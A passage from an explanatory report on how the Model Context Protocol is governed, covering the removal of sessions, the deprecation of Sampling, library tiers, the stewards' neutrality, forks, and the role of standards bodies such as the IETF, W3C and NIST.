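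Alexander rejected making sessions optional because a client couldn't then know in advance which servers used them. A tool list tied to one session might be wrong in the next, so the client would have to keep fetching lists it already had. Suppose a company's agent starts 20 helper agents that each use the same 10 servers. If any server could use sessions, the helpers could need up to 200 requests for tool lists, one for each helper on each server. Without sessions, 10 requests are enough because the helpers can share the results.

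That saving depended on every server following the new revision, so no single firm could have produced it by dropping sessions from its own server. Integrators make this kind of change for a whole system. The stewards could change the specification, but they then had to wait for client and server owners to adopt the change.

Formal objections are hard to find. Alexander answers four likely ones without attributing them to anyone. One is that a server would no longer know when to delete a customer's shopping cart. Alexander replies that clients already ended sessions at unpredictable times, so servers had to let carts expire anyway. Another is that an AI model might miscopy a cart's identifier, or lose it when the host shortens a long conversation. Alexander thinks current models copy identifiers reliably but concedes that shortened conversations are harder to handle.

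Outside the project, InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) describes a sharp split among commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, over whether MCP had become just another web API. They mostly accepted that the change was an improvement. This is weak evidence of consent, because the commenters may not be the people who had to rewrite a server.

### Who had to rewrite what

Alexander's survey of open-source servers also indicates how much work faced the 10 per cent whose code did refer to the session ID. Of all the servers in the sample, 6.3 per cent had only standard setup code to delete or replace with an updated library. Another 3.7 per cent used sessions for something that needed a substitute. Gateways that started a separate program for each session were only 0.7 per cent of the sample, but they were the hardest to change because no simple edit would work.

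A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation similarly predicts modest updates for servers that only look things up and wider changes for those that control a browser or run long workflows. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for online advertising, reported that advertising technology firms had to rebuild their agent servers. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide written a week before the release, Jaiswal (2026) told client developers to prepare to send their version and capabilities with every request.

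*MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* (2026) explains that a client and a server can't communicate if one supports only the new revision and the other supports only the old one. The ticketing firm could handle this the way InfoQ recommends, by running two versions of its server side by side, moving its functions to the new version, and shutting the old one down after its remaining sessions end. The firm didn't have to start on 28 July, but it would have to finish before its customers' hosts dropped support for the old revision.

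### What twelve months protect

Sampling let a server use the host's AI model, so the server's owner didn't need an account with a model provider. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that few clients supported it, that it was difficult to build correctly, and that a hostile server could use it for prompt injection or to extract data. The evidence for low use came from a published list of features that clients support. According to the Model Context Protocol deprecation policy, the project has no shared usage data, so maintainers may have to rely on what library developers report. An integrator, by contrast, could usually find out which parts of its own system used a feature before retiring it.

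One writer on the Agentic AI Foundation blog welcomed the decision with some regret. The writer called Sampling a favorite feature but thought MCP works best when it leaves such matters to other systems.

The deprecation policy requires at least twelve months between the revision that deprecates a feature and its earliest removal. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) register of deprecated features, Sampling can be removed in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. The revision due on 30 March 2027 must therefore still include it, but the next one may leave it out. Removal isn't automatic, and the Core Maintainers can keep a deprecated feature for years.

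The protection has several gaps:

- Sessions got no such period. Developers had less than ten weeks between the locked release candidate and the final text, although they could stay on the old revision.
- The rule preserves a feature but may not preserve the messages it uses. Van Gent promised that nothing would change in the messages themselves during the deprecation period. But the same revision stopped servers from sending requests of their own, so Sampling's original request is gone, as the Model Context Protocol guide to the Python library explains.
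- Core Maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days if attackers are exploiting a feature, or if a published security advisory covers it, and nobody can fix it in place.
- No further proposal is necessary for the removal itself. The Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate had promised a separate one for Sampling, but the policy leaves the decision to the Core Maintainers, subject to the Lead Maintainers' veto.

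The maintainers had a technical reason to remove sessions at once, since a transitional revision with both designs would have delayed the savings from shared tool lists. They wrote about such breaking changes that "we don't intend for that to be the norm". Before this policy, they had added a way to bundle several messages into one in March 2025, then removed it in June. The July decision was better prepared, but the policy won't really be tested until the maintainers badly want to make a change quickly and have to decide whether to follow it.

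### How libraries carry decisions into programs

A specification takes effect only when someone implements it in code, and the stewards have considerable influence over that code because the official libraries belong to the same project. Core Maintainers approve the people who run the libraries and hold administrative rights over the libraries' files. Updated libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# were available when the July revision came out, so many developers could adopt most of the new rules by installing an update.

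The project also ranks its libraries in tiers. It expected a library in Tier 1, the top rank, to support the July revision by release day. Under the deprecation policy, such a library must also label deprecated features in its next version and should show a warning when a program uses them. A library that persistently fails to label them can lose its rank. Developers who write their own message handling get no warning from the libraries and could learn of a removal only when something breaks.

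The conformance suite helps decide the libraries' rankings, and since July, most changes to the protocol's technical rules can't become final until the suite has a matching test. Library developers therefore have a good reason to follow the stewards' decisions. The Model Context Protocol project reported that the Ruby library passed every test for both scored revisions and reached Tier 1. But passing is weaker evidence of safety, since Sun and colleagues found unenforced rules in libraries that had passed.

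The tests also cover only MCP. They can show that the rail agent's library sends a correct tool call, but they don't cover the A2A message that started the booking, the hotel agent's separate purchase or the budget the two bookings share. An integrator would test the booking process for the whole trip. Here the employee's company would have to do that itself, probably without access to the other firms' programs.

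### How neutral the stewards are

Good evidence supports the stewards' neutrality. The license lets anyone use or change the text without paying Anthropic. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, so Anthropic can't take the name back. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all compete with Anthropic, each have an employee in the core group. Firms can add extensions without persuading everyone else to implement them. The project requires maintainers to record their decisions and the supporting discussions on a shared server. A Core Maintainer who settles a dispute within a working group must not have the same employer as either side.

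The argument that the stewards do not act as integrators rests mainly on who can overrule whom. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the donation was meant to keep MCP neutral and open, but it left the governance model unchanged.

Anthropic employees kept the final say over MCP after the company gave up ownership of it. A rival's employee can vote against a proposal, but a Lead Maintainer can veto the result or remove that person from the group. There seems to be no public example of either, so these powers may matter mostly because they lead people to look for a compromise first.

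The stewards' employers can also gain from technical choices that look neutral. Once MCP drops Sampling, a server that needs an AI model has to get one elsewhere, often by paying a provider such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The security reasons for the change are sound, and the extra income is probably small because few clients supported Sampling. Still, nobody in the core group clearly represents the small server owners who will have to open accounts with a provider.

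### Whether a fork is a way out

Anyone who dislikes a decision may fork MCP, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. If the ticketing firm and some allies wanted to keep sessions, they could legally start from the November 2025 revision and publish their own successor, though they would probably have to rename it because of the trademarks.

They would then need other people to adopt it. If a share h of hosts and a share s of servers support the fork, and the two choose independently, a random host and server can use it together with probability

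h × s.

If 10 per cent of clients and 10 per cent of servers adopt a fork of a protocol, only 1 per cent of client-server pairs can use it. The fork is therefore of little use to its first adopter, whereas someone who installs a fork of an ordinary program can benefit immediately. A ticketing firm that adopted a protocol fork would also have to keep supporting the official version to avoid losing customers.

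Forking is a more realistic option for large hosts. If the companies behind the most popular AI applications moved to a fork together, h would jump and server owners would have to follow. A commenter quoted by InfoQ similarly attributed MCP's success to the backing of AI providers, which gave others a reason to implement it. But several of those providers already have employees in MCP's core group, so the right to fork protects firms represented there much better than firms that aren't. It may still restrain the Lead Maintainers, who would risk losing a major host if they used the veto to favor Anthropic.

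Staying on an old revision is an easier way to refuse a change. A client that supports both versions can use the old one with the ticketing firm and the new one with everyone else. But this works only while client developers are willing to maintain both. At the New York meeting, large implementers called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

### Where the formal standards bodies stand

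Three established bodies could take over part of the stewards' role or act as a check on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) write technical standards for the internet and the web. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, mostly publishes voluntary standards and guidance.

The IETF and W3C already shape MCP through the standards it borrows. The check on who issued a login code and the field that ties a token to one server come from IETF standards, and the tracing fields come from W3C. When either body revises one of these standards, MCP's stewards have to decide whether to adopt the change.

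Neither the IETF nor W3C controls the agent protocols. Syed's draft on MCP security is an individual submission to the IETF, and in their talk there, the Huawei engineers proposed work that others would still have to take up. At W3C, a community group is developing WebMCP, and another has discussed agent protocols since 2025. Community groups can publish reports, but these aren't W3C standards.

The IETF could become MCP's steward only if its current stewards handed over control or most implementers moved to an IETF alternative. Google handed over QUIC, a protocol it developed to speed up web connections. An IETF working group began work on it in 2016 and published the standard in 2021. Anyone could take part, and nobody had a lifetime veto. But five years is a long time for agent developers, and MCP's stewards removed sessions from the protocol in under five months. Handing over only the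 login rules might be more practical, since they change less often and already depend on IETF work.

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. This makes NIST more a partner to the stewards than a replacement for them, and it can't change either specification or veto a release. But government agencies and other large buyers can write NIST guidance into their contracts. If those contracts required suppliers to check every token and refuse unsigned agent cards, a supplier that didn't could lose the contract, a penalty neither protocol's stewards can impose.
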